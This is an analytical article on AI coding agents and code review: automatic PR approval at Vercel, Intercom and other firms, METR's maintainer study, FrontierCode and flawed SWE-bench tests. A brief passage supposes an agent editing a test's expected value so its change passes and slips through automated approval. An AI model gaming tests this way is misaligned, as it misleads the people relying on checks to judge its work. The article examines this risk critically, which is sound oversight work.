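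Comparing bytecode is stricter than checking that a page works, since two different sets of instructions can produce the same page. It also suits this part of a browser, where the same script should always give the same bytecode. However, the Rust code has to imitate the quirks of the C++ code until Ladybird retires the old version. Much of Bun would be harder to compare this exactly, because it deals with networks, files and other programs.

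### Why a new feature needs a new standard

Neither method can show whether a new feature is right. Suppose the shop introduces free delivery for orders over €100. For a €120 basket, the old version charges €5 for delivery and the new one charges nothing. A differential test reports this difference, and an old test that checks for the €5 charge fails, even though the shop intended the change. Neither result can show whether the €100 limit should apply to the price before or after the discount. A person has to decide that, or the agent will when it writes the code.

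*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues that rewrites suit agents because the existing application acts as the specification, whereas with new software it may be unclear whether a part should exist at all. The article adds that agents tend to miss an old system's hidden behaviour. Bun's handling of the odd byte in UTF-16 files was one such behaviour.

### GitHub's port of Copilot

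GitHub took a more gradual approach in 2026, when it moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to Rust. Agents wrote most of the new version's more than 800,000 lines in about 14.5 weeks. Toub (2026), the Microsoft engineer who led the work, says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. According to Engineer's Codex, he estimates that it took about $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of his own time.

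Sumner had rejected a gradual port because it needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts. Toub's team accepted that drawback and replaced one component per pull request, shipping 135 releases along the way. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests and reports that the team combined automated tests with human review. The pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines, too many to read each one carefully. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that no person read all 800,000 lines.

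The gradual port did make faults easier to trace. If something broke after a Copilot release, the team could start by checking the few components it had just replaced, whereas a fault in the new Bun could come from anywhere in a million lines.

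## Vercel, Intercom and Customer.io: merging without a human reviewer

By April 2026, Vercel had stopped requiring a person to review every change to its largest codebase. The company hosts websites and maintains Next.js, a popular toolkit for building them. It tried to identify changes that were unlikely to do much harm and let those merge without a reviewer. Unlike Sumner and Kling, it had no finished older version to check new code against.

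Vercel's largest monorepo holds the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages, dashboards and internal tools, and gets more than 400 pull requests (PRs) a week. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) report in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that a PR used to take an average of 29 hours to merge once it was ready for review. Reviewers approved over half of the PRs without commenting and 18% in under five minutes. These figures led Vercel to ask what most reviews were protecting it from.

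### How Vercel sorts and approves changes

Google's Gemini model reads each PR's title, description and diff, then labels the change high or low risk. High-risk changes affect sign-in, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure, and a person must still approve them. Low-risk changes include styling, documentation, tests, refactoring and features that are still switched off. Gemini has to quote lines from the diff before it gives a label, which keeps it from relying on the title. Whatever label Gemini gives, a PR that changes 100 or more files counts as high risk, and changes to certain protected files need a person's approval.

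If a PR's risk label is low, Vercel's agent approves it. GitHub can count a bot's approval toward the number required to merge, as Anthropic points out, so the PR can then merge without a person's approval. Phamous and colleagues say that an agent "reviews and merges" these changes, but the model they describe only estimates risk. It can't run the code or open other files, and it doesn't assess whether the change works.

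The sorting also lets some risky changes through. Gemini labels as high risk 93% of changes that affect data integrity and 92% of those that affect security. The remaining 7% and 8% can merge unread unless one of the fixed rules stops them. Gemini labels only 0.2% of styling changes and 0.4% of documentation changes as high risk, so it rarely sends harmless changes to a reviewer.

Vercel introduced the system in three phases:

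- In the silent phase, the label appeared on each PR for information only. The team compared the labels with its own judgement and spent about three weeks rewriting the model's instructions.
- In the visible phase, the agent commented on every PR with the label and its reasons. Engineers could click "Incorrect?", and the team turned confirmed mistakes into test cases for the classifier.
- In the enforcement phase, the agent began approving low-risk PRs. Authors could still ask a colleague to review anything.

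The team decided in advance to end the trial if reverts rose above 5.1% of PRs (three times the usual 1.7%), if rollbacks rose above 7.2 a week, or if engineers turned against the system. Setting limits early makes it harder to explain away bad results, but the revert limit was loose. At 400 PRs a week, it allowed about 20 reverts instead of the usual 7. If all 13 extra reverts had come from the roughly 230 PRs that now skip review each week, Vercel could have reverted nearly 6% of those without ending the trial. Phamous and colleagues also mention a 1% safety threshold for unreviewed changes, which is much more useful.

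The trial stayed within every limit, and Vercel made the system permanent in this codebase. Average merge time fell from 29 hours to 10.9, and the number of PRs per author rose from 2.6 a week to 3.8. Reviewers' load dropped from 13 PRs a week to just over 5. Engineers began merging more in the evenings and at weekends, since they no longer had to wait for a colleague to be online.

Vercel says that 58% of all PRs in the codebase now merge without a human reviewer. The share appears to have been lower in its trial, where 671 of 1,184 low-risk PRs (57%) skipped review. High-risk PRs can't skip review, so including them would bring the share below 57%. The 58% either comes from a different period or refers only to low-risk PRs.

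### What no reverts in 671 changes can show

Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk PRs that skipped review and 2 (0.39%) of the 513 that people reviewed. Phamous and colleagues conclude that skipping review "made no measurable difference".

A record of no reverts doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Vercel puts the upper limit at 0.6%, using a formula called the Wilson interval. The interval includes every possible rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the rate observed. When n changes produce no reverts, that means:

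p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Squaring both sides, dividing by p and rearranging gives:

p ≤ 3.84 / (n + 3.84) = 3.84 / 674.84 ≈ 0.57%

None of the 671 changes in the trial were reverted. If the true revert rate were 0.57%, which would mean one or two reverts a week among the changes that skip review, there would be only about a 2% chance of that result. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large problem.

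It says much less about whether review helps. Suppose review made no difference, so that each of the two reverts could have fallen on any of the 1,184 low-risk PRs. The chance that both fell on reviewed ones is:

(513 / 1184) × (512 / 1183) ≈ 0.19

This is the p-value from Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. If review made no difference, a split like Vercel's would still happen by chance almost one time in five, so it isn't evidence that unreviewed changes are safer. It isn't good evidence that they are equally safe either, because reverts of low-risk changes are too rare for a trial of this size to reliably detect a difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the revert rate from 0.39%, Vercel would need about 6,000 PRs with review and 6,000 without, which is every PR the codebase receives in 30 weeks.

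Engineers also chose whether to ask for a review. They were probably more likely to ask when they felt unsure about a change, which would make the reviewed changes riskier on average. Skipping review could then cause some harm that the comparison wouldn't show. Vercel could have avoided this by randomly choosing which low-risk PRs needed a reviewer.

The revert count probably also misses some faults in low-risk changes. If an unreviewed PR puts a wrong instruction in the documentation, nobody may notice for months, and then an engineer will probably correct the sentence rather than revert the PR. Phamous and colleagues don't say how long they followed each PR after it merged.

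Rollbacks fell from 2.8 a week to 1.9, and no automatically approved PR caused any of them. But at 400 PRs a week, the trial's counts represent only three or four weeks of work, so the drop amounts to about three fewer rollbacks, which could easily be luck. One rollback followed an incident caused by a change to how the site redirects visitors. Gemini had labelled that change high risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it.

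### Intercom: small changes that come with tests

At Intercom, a customer-support software company now called Fin, AI approved over 19% of PRs in the two main codebases with no human reviewer. Agents did most of the work on over 93% of the PRs there. Unlike Vercel's classifier, Intercom's system looks for faults. According to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, published in April 2026, separate agents check whether the description makes sense, whether the diff matches it, whether the logic is correct and whether the change is safe. They also trace a change's effects in other files. In one trial on old PRs, the system objected to a one-line change to on-screen text. Intercom's engineers assumed the objection was a mistake until they saw that the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code.

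The system approves only small changes. In Fin's *2×*, chief technology officer Darragh Curran says 86% of the automatically approved PRs were 20 lines or fewer. Intercom engineer Brian Scanlan says in DX's recorded talk *Doubling the productivity of your engineering team using AI* that the system won't approve a change that has no test. It also leaves busy or critical code, such as important database transactions, to people.

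Intercom began with a pilot of just over 100 PRs and reverted none of them. The formula used for Vercel's trial gives an upper limit of 3.7% on the revert rate for 100 changes with no reverts, so the pilot could have missed a serious problem. In the first four weeks of wider use, 497 PRs written entirely by Claude and approved by the AI system went to production. Intercom doesn't give a revert rate for those.

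Intercom does report that it reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. On the frontend, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. These figures compare changes by who wrote them, not by who approved them. The post introduces them as a broader look at AI-written code, "beyond the approval pipeline itself", although the sentence after the figures describes the AI-written code as "reviewed and approved through our automated pipeline". North (2026), who describes a similar system at the backup company Rewind in *Review is the bottleneck now*, also interprets the figures as a comparison by author.

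The difference matters because people probably approved most of the AI-written code. If agents worked on 93% of PRs and the AI system approved 19%, it approved at most about a fifth of the agents' PRs. The comparison is also unfair to human authors, because the 7% of PRs that agents didn't work on are likely to include unusually difficult changes and urgent repairs, which any author would get wrong more often.

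Intercom also reports that downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% over 11 months while deployments doubled. Automatic approval can't explain much of the drop because, according to Curran, it was only a few weeks old at the time. The company deploys a merged change in about 12 minutes on average and expects the engineer responsible to watch it go live and roll it back if necessary. These practices limit the damage from a fault but don't prevent it.

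### Customer.io: 500 approvals without an incident

Customer.io, which businesses use to message their customers, reports over 500 AI-approved pull requests (PRs) in three months with no production incidents. Bates says in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that the AI system approves over 60% of the company's PRs.

The system first rates a change's complexity by its length and how many parts of the code it crosses, then raises the rating if the change affects something sensitive, such as permissions. It then looks at evidence that the change is safe, including tests and rollback plans. A 500-line refactoring across 15 files counts as complex even if it has excellent tests. Tests can strengthen the case that a complex change is safe, but architectural and infrastructure changes go to a person however good the evidence is.

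Bates gives an example of a fault that tests missed. A developer wrote a job to find inactive users. The job needed each user's ID, activity count and last active date, which the developer supplied in an existing data object, and the tests passed. But the object also contained the user's whole record, including name and email address, and the job sent all of it to an outside service that stores whatever it receives. The AI reviewer traced the data through the code and referred the change to a person. An ordinary test would have caught this only if someone had thought to check that the job sent nothing extra.

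The record of no incidents is limited evidence of safety, because incidents are rarer than reverts. If one routine change in 500 normally causes an incident, there is a 37% chance of getting through 500 changes without one. Bates doesn't say how often Customer.io's human-approved changes cause incidents, so there is no baseline to compare this record with.

### How much faster the changes merge

All these companies report large savings in time, but their comparisons differ:

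| Company | Comparison figure | With automatic approval | What the figures compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | 29 hours (average) | 10.9 hours | All PRs, before and after |
| Intercom | 75.8 minutes (median) | 14.6 minutes | All PRs and AI-approved ones |
| Customer.io | 3.5 hours (median) | 33 minutes | PRs before the system and AI-approved ones |
| Ona | 4.1 hours (median) | 1.1 hours | Human-written PRs, before and after |

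Intercom and Customer.io compare their easiest changes with a mix of easy and hard ones, and easy changes probably merged faster even when people reviewed them. At Customer.io, high-risk PRs took about a day to get approval, longer than the old median for all PRs. Vercel's before-and-after comparison is better because it includes the PRs that still need a reviewer.

Waiting times at Vercel also varied widely. During the trial, half of the PRs that skipped review merged within half an hour, and half of the reviewed ones merged within 2.3 hours, a difference of less than two hours. The big savings were among the slowest tenth, where skipping review saved more than two days. The 29-hour average is therefore probably due more to some PRs that waited for days than to a long wait for every PR.

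Ona, which sells the reviewing agent it uses, kept a person in charge of merging. Stark (2026) reports in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* that the median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes. Engineers then merged the change themselves, usually while they still had it in mind. This suggests that most of the delay came from waiting for a colleague, and that a company can save that time without letting a bot merge code. Ona changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time, so not all the gain came from the agent.

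### Separating the tests, the sorting and the AI review

Sorting PRs by risk probably accounts for much of the good safety record. Vercel normally reverted 1.7% of all PRs, but only 0.39% of the low-risk ones that people reviewed during the trial. Low-risk changes go wrong less often, or at least less noticeably. Review can't explain the gap, because people had reviewed the PRs behind both figures.

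Meta's larger system shows how strong this effect can be. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report over 331,000 changes merged after automated review. Meta reverted changes that went through the system a third as often as its other changes, and they caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But one layer of the system is a model that predicts which changes will cause incidents. As an example of its accuracy, Adams and colleagues describe flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes would then cause 40% of the incidents, and their incident rate relative to the flagged changes would be:

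(0.4 / 0.9) ÷ (0.6 / 0.1) ≈ 0.07

The unflagged changes would cause incidents about one fourteenth as often as flagged ones, even if every change got the same review. For most AI-written changes, Meta's system accepts only the safest half or fifth, so sorting could explain even more of its result. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random and that other differences may have affected the figures.

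The evidence for the AI reviewers consists mainly of individual catches and agreement with people. Intercom had engineers label sample PRs and started using its system once the AI matched their decisions well over 90% of the time. At Rewind, people also reviewed PRs that the AI had approved in the first two weeks, and they agreed with it about 99% of the time. It is hard to rely on these figures while arguing that human review is weak, because a system can match a careless reviewer by approving nearly everything. Fin's *Webinar Q&A* describes a better check, in which Intercom's team tests the reviewer on past PRs with confirmed faults after every change to its instructions. The company hasn't published how many of those faults the reviewer finds.

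None of the three companies reports how many faults its tests catch. Vercel's comparison of reviewed and unreviewed changes can't show this, because the tests presumably ran on both. Phamous and colleagues don't say which tests a PR has to pass. Bates explains how Customer.io's system weighs tests as evidence but doesn't say how large or reliable the company's test suite is.

Of the three companies, Intercom says the most about its tests. In *Shipping is your heartbeat*, Sherlock writes that its main application has over three million lines of code and more than 100,000 tests, which typically finish in about three minutes. The growing volume of agent-written code had slowed the tests down and made them far more expensive to run. Scanlan says that the company "aggressively" skips flaky tests and considers any single test worth little, though an agent now repairs many of the flaky ones. A skipped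 test can't block a faulty change, so the suite checks less on any given day than its size suggests.

Intercom's rule that every approved change needs a test also doesn't guarantee a useful test. A test can run the new code without checking its result, like the two bare calls to the shop's discount function. Rewind has a separate AI reviewer that checks whether the tests verify the new behaviour or merely load the code. Rewind also keeps CI as a separate gate, so the AI's approval can't replace a passing test run.

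Vercel treats changes to tests as low risk. If an agent opened a PR that only changed the expected value in the shop's discount test from 4500 to 5000, Vercel's system would probably approve it without human review. Intercom's earliest version also approved changes to tests by fixed rules. Meta is more careful in one respect, because it bars any bulk-editing task with "test" in its name from merging automatically, so that agents don't alter the testing system without oversight. Its AI reviewer still counts adding a test as a safe change, though.

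### Was human review already weak?

Phamous and colleagues call mandatory review "theater" because 52% of the reviews produced no comment. Some of those reviewers surely approved without reading, but a careful reviewer should also leave no comment when a change is fine, as nearly all low-risk changes are. Even when review was voluntary, people left no comment on 70% of the low-risk PRs they reviewed.

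Vercel's figures suggest that review caught some problems. Reviewers formally asked for changes on 0.9% of low-risk PRs. That is about 5 PRs if the percentage covers only the 513 that people reviewed, or about 11 if it covers all 1,184, compared with 2 reverts. At the same rates, reviewers would have sent back between 6 and 14 of the 671 PRs that skipped review. Vercel merged those PRs and never reverted them, so the problems may have been small, or nobody has noticed them yet.

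Intercom points out that people had reviewed and approved every product change that caused an outage. But approval was compulsory, so people had also approved the changes that didn't cause one. To judge whether review helped, Intercom would need to know how many faulty changes its reviewers stopped.

The better argument for dropping some reviews is that reviewers' time is limited. When Vercel's reviewers had fewer PRs to read, large high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk PRs, up from 6.3%. The extra time may have helped, and so may the agent's new comment warning that a change was high risk. If the improvement is real, it could easily outweigh a few extra faults in styling and documentation.

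Code review also does more than find faults. The newsletter Engineering Enablement cites a Microsoft study in which only 14% of review comments concerned defects. Developers in that study also used reviews to discuss other solutions and to learn what their colleagues were building, and a revert rate can't measure the loss of these benefits.

Human reviewers also know things that nobody has written in the code. A technical lead writing for the programming site freeCodeCamp describes an agent that built three new features on an old login system the company was trying to retire. The tests passed because user records still existed in both the old and new systems. The lead caught the mistake because they remembered a six-month-old Slack discussion of the plan to retire the old one. An AI reviewer could have caught it too if the team had written the rule down where the reviewer would find it. Intercom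 has its engineers write this kind of guidance, but they have to realise that a rule needs writing down.

### Atomic Object: optional review with unreliable tests

A team at a client of the software consultancy Atomic Object dropped mandatory review before its tests were ready, making an AI tool's approval enough to merge any change. Less than a week later, an Atomic Object developer wrote in *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review* that the automated tests had gaps and that the end-to-end suite was "too flaky to truly rely on".

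The team tried to make up for this with a few agreements. People would still review every change to the data model or API. Authors would decide whether other substantial changes needed a reviewer, everyone would hear about every PR, and the team would invest in better tests.

Most of these agreements lasted only a few weeks. According to Atomic Object's *Here's What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment*, written a couple of months later, developers stopped asking for reviews even on risky changes, and the work on tests never became a priority. The team was under pressure to deliver, and the merge gate didn't enforce the agreements. At Vercel, by contrast, engineers can't merge a high-risk change until a person approves it.

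The developer found the AI reviewers fairly good at catching bugs, and good enough at checking business requirements when the descriptions were clear. But when code worked, they approved it without suggesting a simpler design or pointing out that someone had already solved the same problem. The team worked remotely, and developers gradually lost track of their colleagues' work, which made it harder to offer help. The account includes no count of faults or failed deployments, so it doesn't show whether the software got worse.

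The same developer later found optional review more manageable on a smaller team that shared an office. People there trusted one another and could see what their colleagues were working on, so they depended less on review to find out.

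## METR's study: maintainers judge patches that passed the tests

Vercel's and Intercom's revert rates measure how often a team regretted a change enough to undo it, but not how many changes a reviewer who knew the code would have refused. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured this by showing 296 AI-written patches (sets of code edits) to four developers who maintain the projects concerned and asking whether they would merge them. Even after correcting for inconsistent reviewing, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests.

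### How the study worked

The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that AI companies widely used to report their models' progress in coding. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how it works. Each of its 500 problems is an issue (a bug report or request) that developers resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other passes on the old code and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything those tests cover.

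This is in one respect a stronger check than most of the teams described so far have, because people wrote the tests and the agent can't see or edit them. The tasks are also small. The research group Epoch AI reports that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of them in under an hour. The human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average.

METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one of Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one of pytest (a testing tool). Together they covered 95 issues. The 296 patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests. METR used the 31 that had failed for a separate check.

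The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub as they would any pull request, except that METR asked them to ignore missing tests. They either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and didn't tell the maintainers who wrote each patch. Some maintainers may still have recognised an old fix or guessed from the style.

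### Correcting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their own projects had merged every one. But they rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so the final decision seems to depend partly on the reviewer's taste.

METR therefore treats 68% as full marks and divides every acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accepted patches for 34% of the issues a model attempted, the corrected figure is:

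0.34 ÷ 0.68 = 50%

Before this correction, the maintainers' merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test pass rate, and afterwards it was 24.2 points below. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of issues and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or about 33% after the correction. Maintainers therefore rejected about six in ten of the passing patches, or about four in ten after the correction. The corrected figure is slightly better for the agents than the "roughly half" in METR's summary.

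The 68% figure comes from only 47 patches, so sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 54% to 80%. A raw 34% would be adjusted to 63% at the low end of that range and 43% at the high end. METR's error margins leave out this uncertainty, but the gap is too large for it to explain. The gap also appeared in all three projects, from 18 points at scikit-learn to 43 at pytest.

METR also found that the models' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly when maintainers judged the patches than when the tests did. It calls this evidence weak. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a margin of error several times larger.

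### Which rejections a better test could have prevented

Of the three main reasons maintainers gave for rejecting patches that had passed the tests, the most serious was that the patch didn't do what it was supposed to do. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of rejections to such errors.

METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, contains an example of this kind of error. An agent had to make Hypothesis, a tool that generates test data, accept type aliases (alternative names for kinds of data). Its patch looked up the original type behind the alias and generated data for that type. But users can register their own generators for aliases, and the patch ignored those generators. The project's developers had written ten tests for this feature, and only the last two caught the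 fault. Better tests can catch errors like this one if someone thinks of the case.

The second reason was that a patch broke other code. Suppose the online shop asks an agent to show discounts in whole euros, and the agent does this by changing a shared rounding function. The checkout page looks right, but invoices now lose their cents. An invoice test would catch this too. Without one, the patch passes the tests, but a maintainer who remembers that invoices use the same function will object. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul points out that METR's maintainers rarely gave this reason, and takes this as a sign that patches which pass the tests usually work within the project.

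The third reason was poor code quality, which includes bad style and ignoring a project's conventions. In the 2025 study, an agent wrote a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji, and it passed all 26 of the developers' tests. But it was longer than the human version, repeated unnecessary checks, and did its own counting when the project already had a function for that. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to make it mergeable.

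Tests of the function's results can't reject this code, because it returns the same results as the human version. A linter can catch bad formatting, and a team can forbid a known kind of duplication, as OpenAI's engineers did after their Friday clean-ups. But only a reviewer, human or AI, who knows that a function already exists can recognise that it would do the job.

Ritter says that good style is partly a matter of opinion. The maintainers' treatment of the human patches supports this, but METR's correction already accounts for much of it. The reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude Opus 4 satisfied maintainers barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but with Opus 4 many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

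### What the study can't show about current agents

The maintainers couldn't run CI because METR had loaded the patches into old versions of the projects. They may have rejected some patches over formatting problems. With CI, a linter would have reported these problems and an agent would have fixed them before review. The maintainers reviewed the human patches under the same conditions, so the correction should remove part of this effect.

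A larger limitation is that each agent had only one attempt. On a real project, a maintainer could tell the agent to use the existing function and review the new version a few minutes later. The agents at OpenAI and Anthropic go through several such rounds before a merge. METR therefore says that its results don't show a limit on what agents can do, and that better instructions might solve many of the quality problems.

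In another respect, the study was lenient, because the maintainers ignored missing tests. But in the 2025 study, all four reviewed patches that passed the developers' tests had inadequate tests of their own.

The models in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so its figures are out of date. According to The Decoder, the study's co-author Joel Becker said that AI capabilities were doubling every three to six months, fast enough to close even a tenfold gap quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that capabilities are still improving rapidly and that the improvement is becoming harder to measure.

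Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building text terminals, and estimates that about 80% of its incoming pull requests involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he says that over the past year AI fixes have gone from "flat-out wrong" or superficial to roughly right.

### FrontierCode: turning a maintainer's judgement into checks

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, made a newer benchmark called FrontierCode that grades agents' work by whether a maintainer would merge it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote the first 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. Software, rather than a maintainer, checks each patch against the developers' written list of what they would look for in that task.

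Some criteria are ordinary tests. Others limit which files the agent may change, or use a language model to judge the style. A correct solution may use different names from those in a test, so another model can adapt the test to the agent's code before the test runs. The benchmark also runs the agent's own new tests on the old code, where they have to fail, because tests that pass there can't have been checking the fix. Any team could add this check to its CI.

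Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on, and a patch that misses any of them scores zero. Otherwise, the score is based on how many of the task's criteria the patch satisfies, weighted by importance.

One task is to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` that prints warnings, and to use it everywhere the program issues one. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and the rest directly to the same place. The user sees the correct output. But if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. A test of the current output can't detect this fault, so the maintainer made incorrect use of the function a blocker.

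Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* followed in October 2026, with larger tasks, 43% more blockers and more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a bug report describes a fault in one part of the code and the same fault exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, and the next model, Grok 4.7, 28.6%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

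Fable's score of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of its attempts met every blocker, because a patch that misses one scores zero and no patch can score above 100%. The true share is probably higher, since few patches are likely to be perfect, so the score doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the patches. Even so, the best agents seem to produce many patches that a maintainer would send back.

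These results aren't comparable with METR's because the tasks are much larger than its 17-line fixes. The score also combines patches that fail tests with patches that fail on quality, so it can't show whether the gap between passing tests and meeting the quality standard has narrowed.

Human code wasn't perfect here either. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the one the project had merged, and Cognition says its checks often found subtle errors in the originals. One of its agents found a security hole in a project's code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

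FrontierCode shows that software can check much of what maintainers care about, but the checks take a long time to write. The first 150 tasks took over 6,000 hours to prepare, an average of more than 40 hours each, and most of the criteria apply to only one task. A team can't spend that long writing criteria for a change that an agent makes in ten minutes. It can reuse the general checks, such as running new tests on the old code, and leave the task-specific ones to a reviewer.

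### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also fail a patch that deserves to pass. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the benchmark's tests, and checked this by showing them the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues. A maintainer would have merged a failed patch for only one of those issues (3.7%).

OpenAI found far more faulty tests in an audit it published in February 2026. It examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. In about 82 of them (59.4%), the tests or the description had serious flaws.

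The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one particular solution. One problem was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, read type labels when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the developers had created for their own fix. That name isn't in the issue, so a correct patch that uses a different name fails immediately.

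In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue didn't request. One issue reported that a function in the mathematics library SymPy missed a root of an equation. The developers had fixed that bug and two others that the issue didn't mention in the same pull request, and the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the reported bug but failed on the other two.

METR's and OpenAI's figures differ partly because OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model couldn't solve reliably in 64 attempts, which are likely to include problems with unfair tests. METR's sample wasn't random either, and it was so small that one case in 27 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 18%.

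OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject a correct solution, whereas METR counted problems where the tests had rejected an actual patch that a maintainer would merge. A badly written patch that the tests rejected for using the wrong function name would support OpenAI's finding but not METR's, because a maintainer wouldn't merge it.

This kind of error matters more with better agents. Suppose 50 of 500 problems have tests that reject every correct patch. An agent that solves half of the other 450 fails 275 problems, and the faulty tests account for 18% of those failures. An agent that solves 95% of the 450 fails only about 73, and the faulty tests account for 69%. A team with a weak agent can usually assume that a failed test means bad code, but that assumption becomes less safe as the agent improves.

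If the tests rejected more good patches than METR found, METR has overstated the gap between test scores and merge decisions. But its finding about patches that passed the tests would still hold.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the issue and the exact fix. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

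OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. Some have the same overly strict tests, while others have tests that check too little, so incomplete work passes. Human reviewers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the 731 tasks, and OpenAI's agents did so in 4.1%.

OpenAI explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, and that these tests don't define what every correct solution must do. The same is true of tests in a company's own codebase. An agent that can read a test will use the function name the test calls, but it can't do this when the tests are hidden, which is a good reason for StrongDM to write its hidden scenarios in terms of what a user does.

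### Why agents' pull requests stay unmerged

Benchmarks leave out much of what happens to a pull request on a real project. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examines 33,596 pull requests that five agents opened in GitHub projects that more than 100 users had starred (bookmarked). The projects merged 71% of them. Documentation changes had the highest merge rate, at 84%, compared with 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements.

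The overall figure looks much better than METR's, but it depends heavily on who decides whether to merge. When someone uses OpenAI's Codex, Cursor or Claude Code, the pull request usually comes from that person's own account, and the same person often merges it. Copilot and Devin have their own accounts, so somebody else has to accept their work. Ehsani and colleagues' counts work out to merge rates of 81% for the first group and 48% for the second. The agents also differ in ability and in the tasks people give them, so the difference in rates doesn't isolate the effect of an outside reviewer.

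Ehsani and colleagues examined 600 rejected pull requests and attributed 17% of the rejections to failed builds or tests and about 6% to wrong or incomplete code. In 38% of cases, no person had responded meaningfully, and 23% duplicated other work. Each additional failed CI check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge.

*Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) covers only the 8,106 bug fixes in the same data. Of 326 that projects had closed without merging, 22.1% addressed a problem that another pull request had already solved, 18.1% failed tests, and 15.3% were wrong or incomplete. Reviewers decided that one fix in this last group, for inconsistent handling of division by zero, wasn't valid. Codex accounted for 50 of the 59 test failures, while Copilot's fixes were more often redundant or wrong.

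Tests can't detect most of these problems. A duplicate fix or a feature that nobody wants may pass every test. A team that lets agents merge changes on test results alone needs another way to decide whether a change should be made, such as having a person assign the task, as Stripe does.

Reviewers want more than a passing test run. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that they didn't reject AI-written pull requests on principle. They were willing to spend effort on one if it had a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, and evidence beyond CI that it worked. They also wanted someone to answer their questions and take responsibility for the code after the merge. If these are missing, the reviewer has to do the work instead, which Roy calls "reviewability debt".

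### Faster code that nobody timed

Performance fixes are especially hard to judge from ordinary tests. If an agent rewrites a slow function, the tests should pass both before and after, whether or not the new version is faster, so somebody has to measure the speed.

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, identified 1,262 performance fixes by six agents in a later version of the same GitHub data. Only 11% included a performance test or benchmark. Projects merged 57% of the fixes they had decided on, and fixes that came with tests were merged no more often than the rest. The project's experience with agents mattered more. Projects that had merged none of an agent's earlier pull requests accepted roughly a third of that agent's performance fixes, while those with a long record of merges accepted about 70%.

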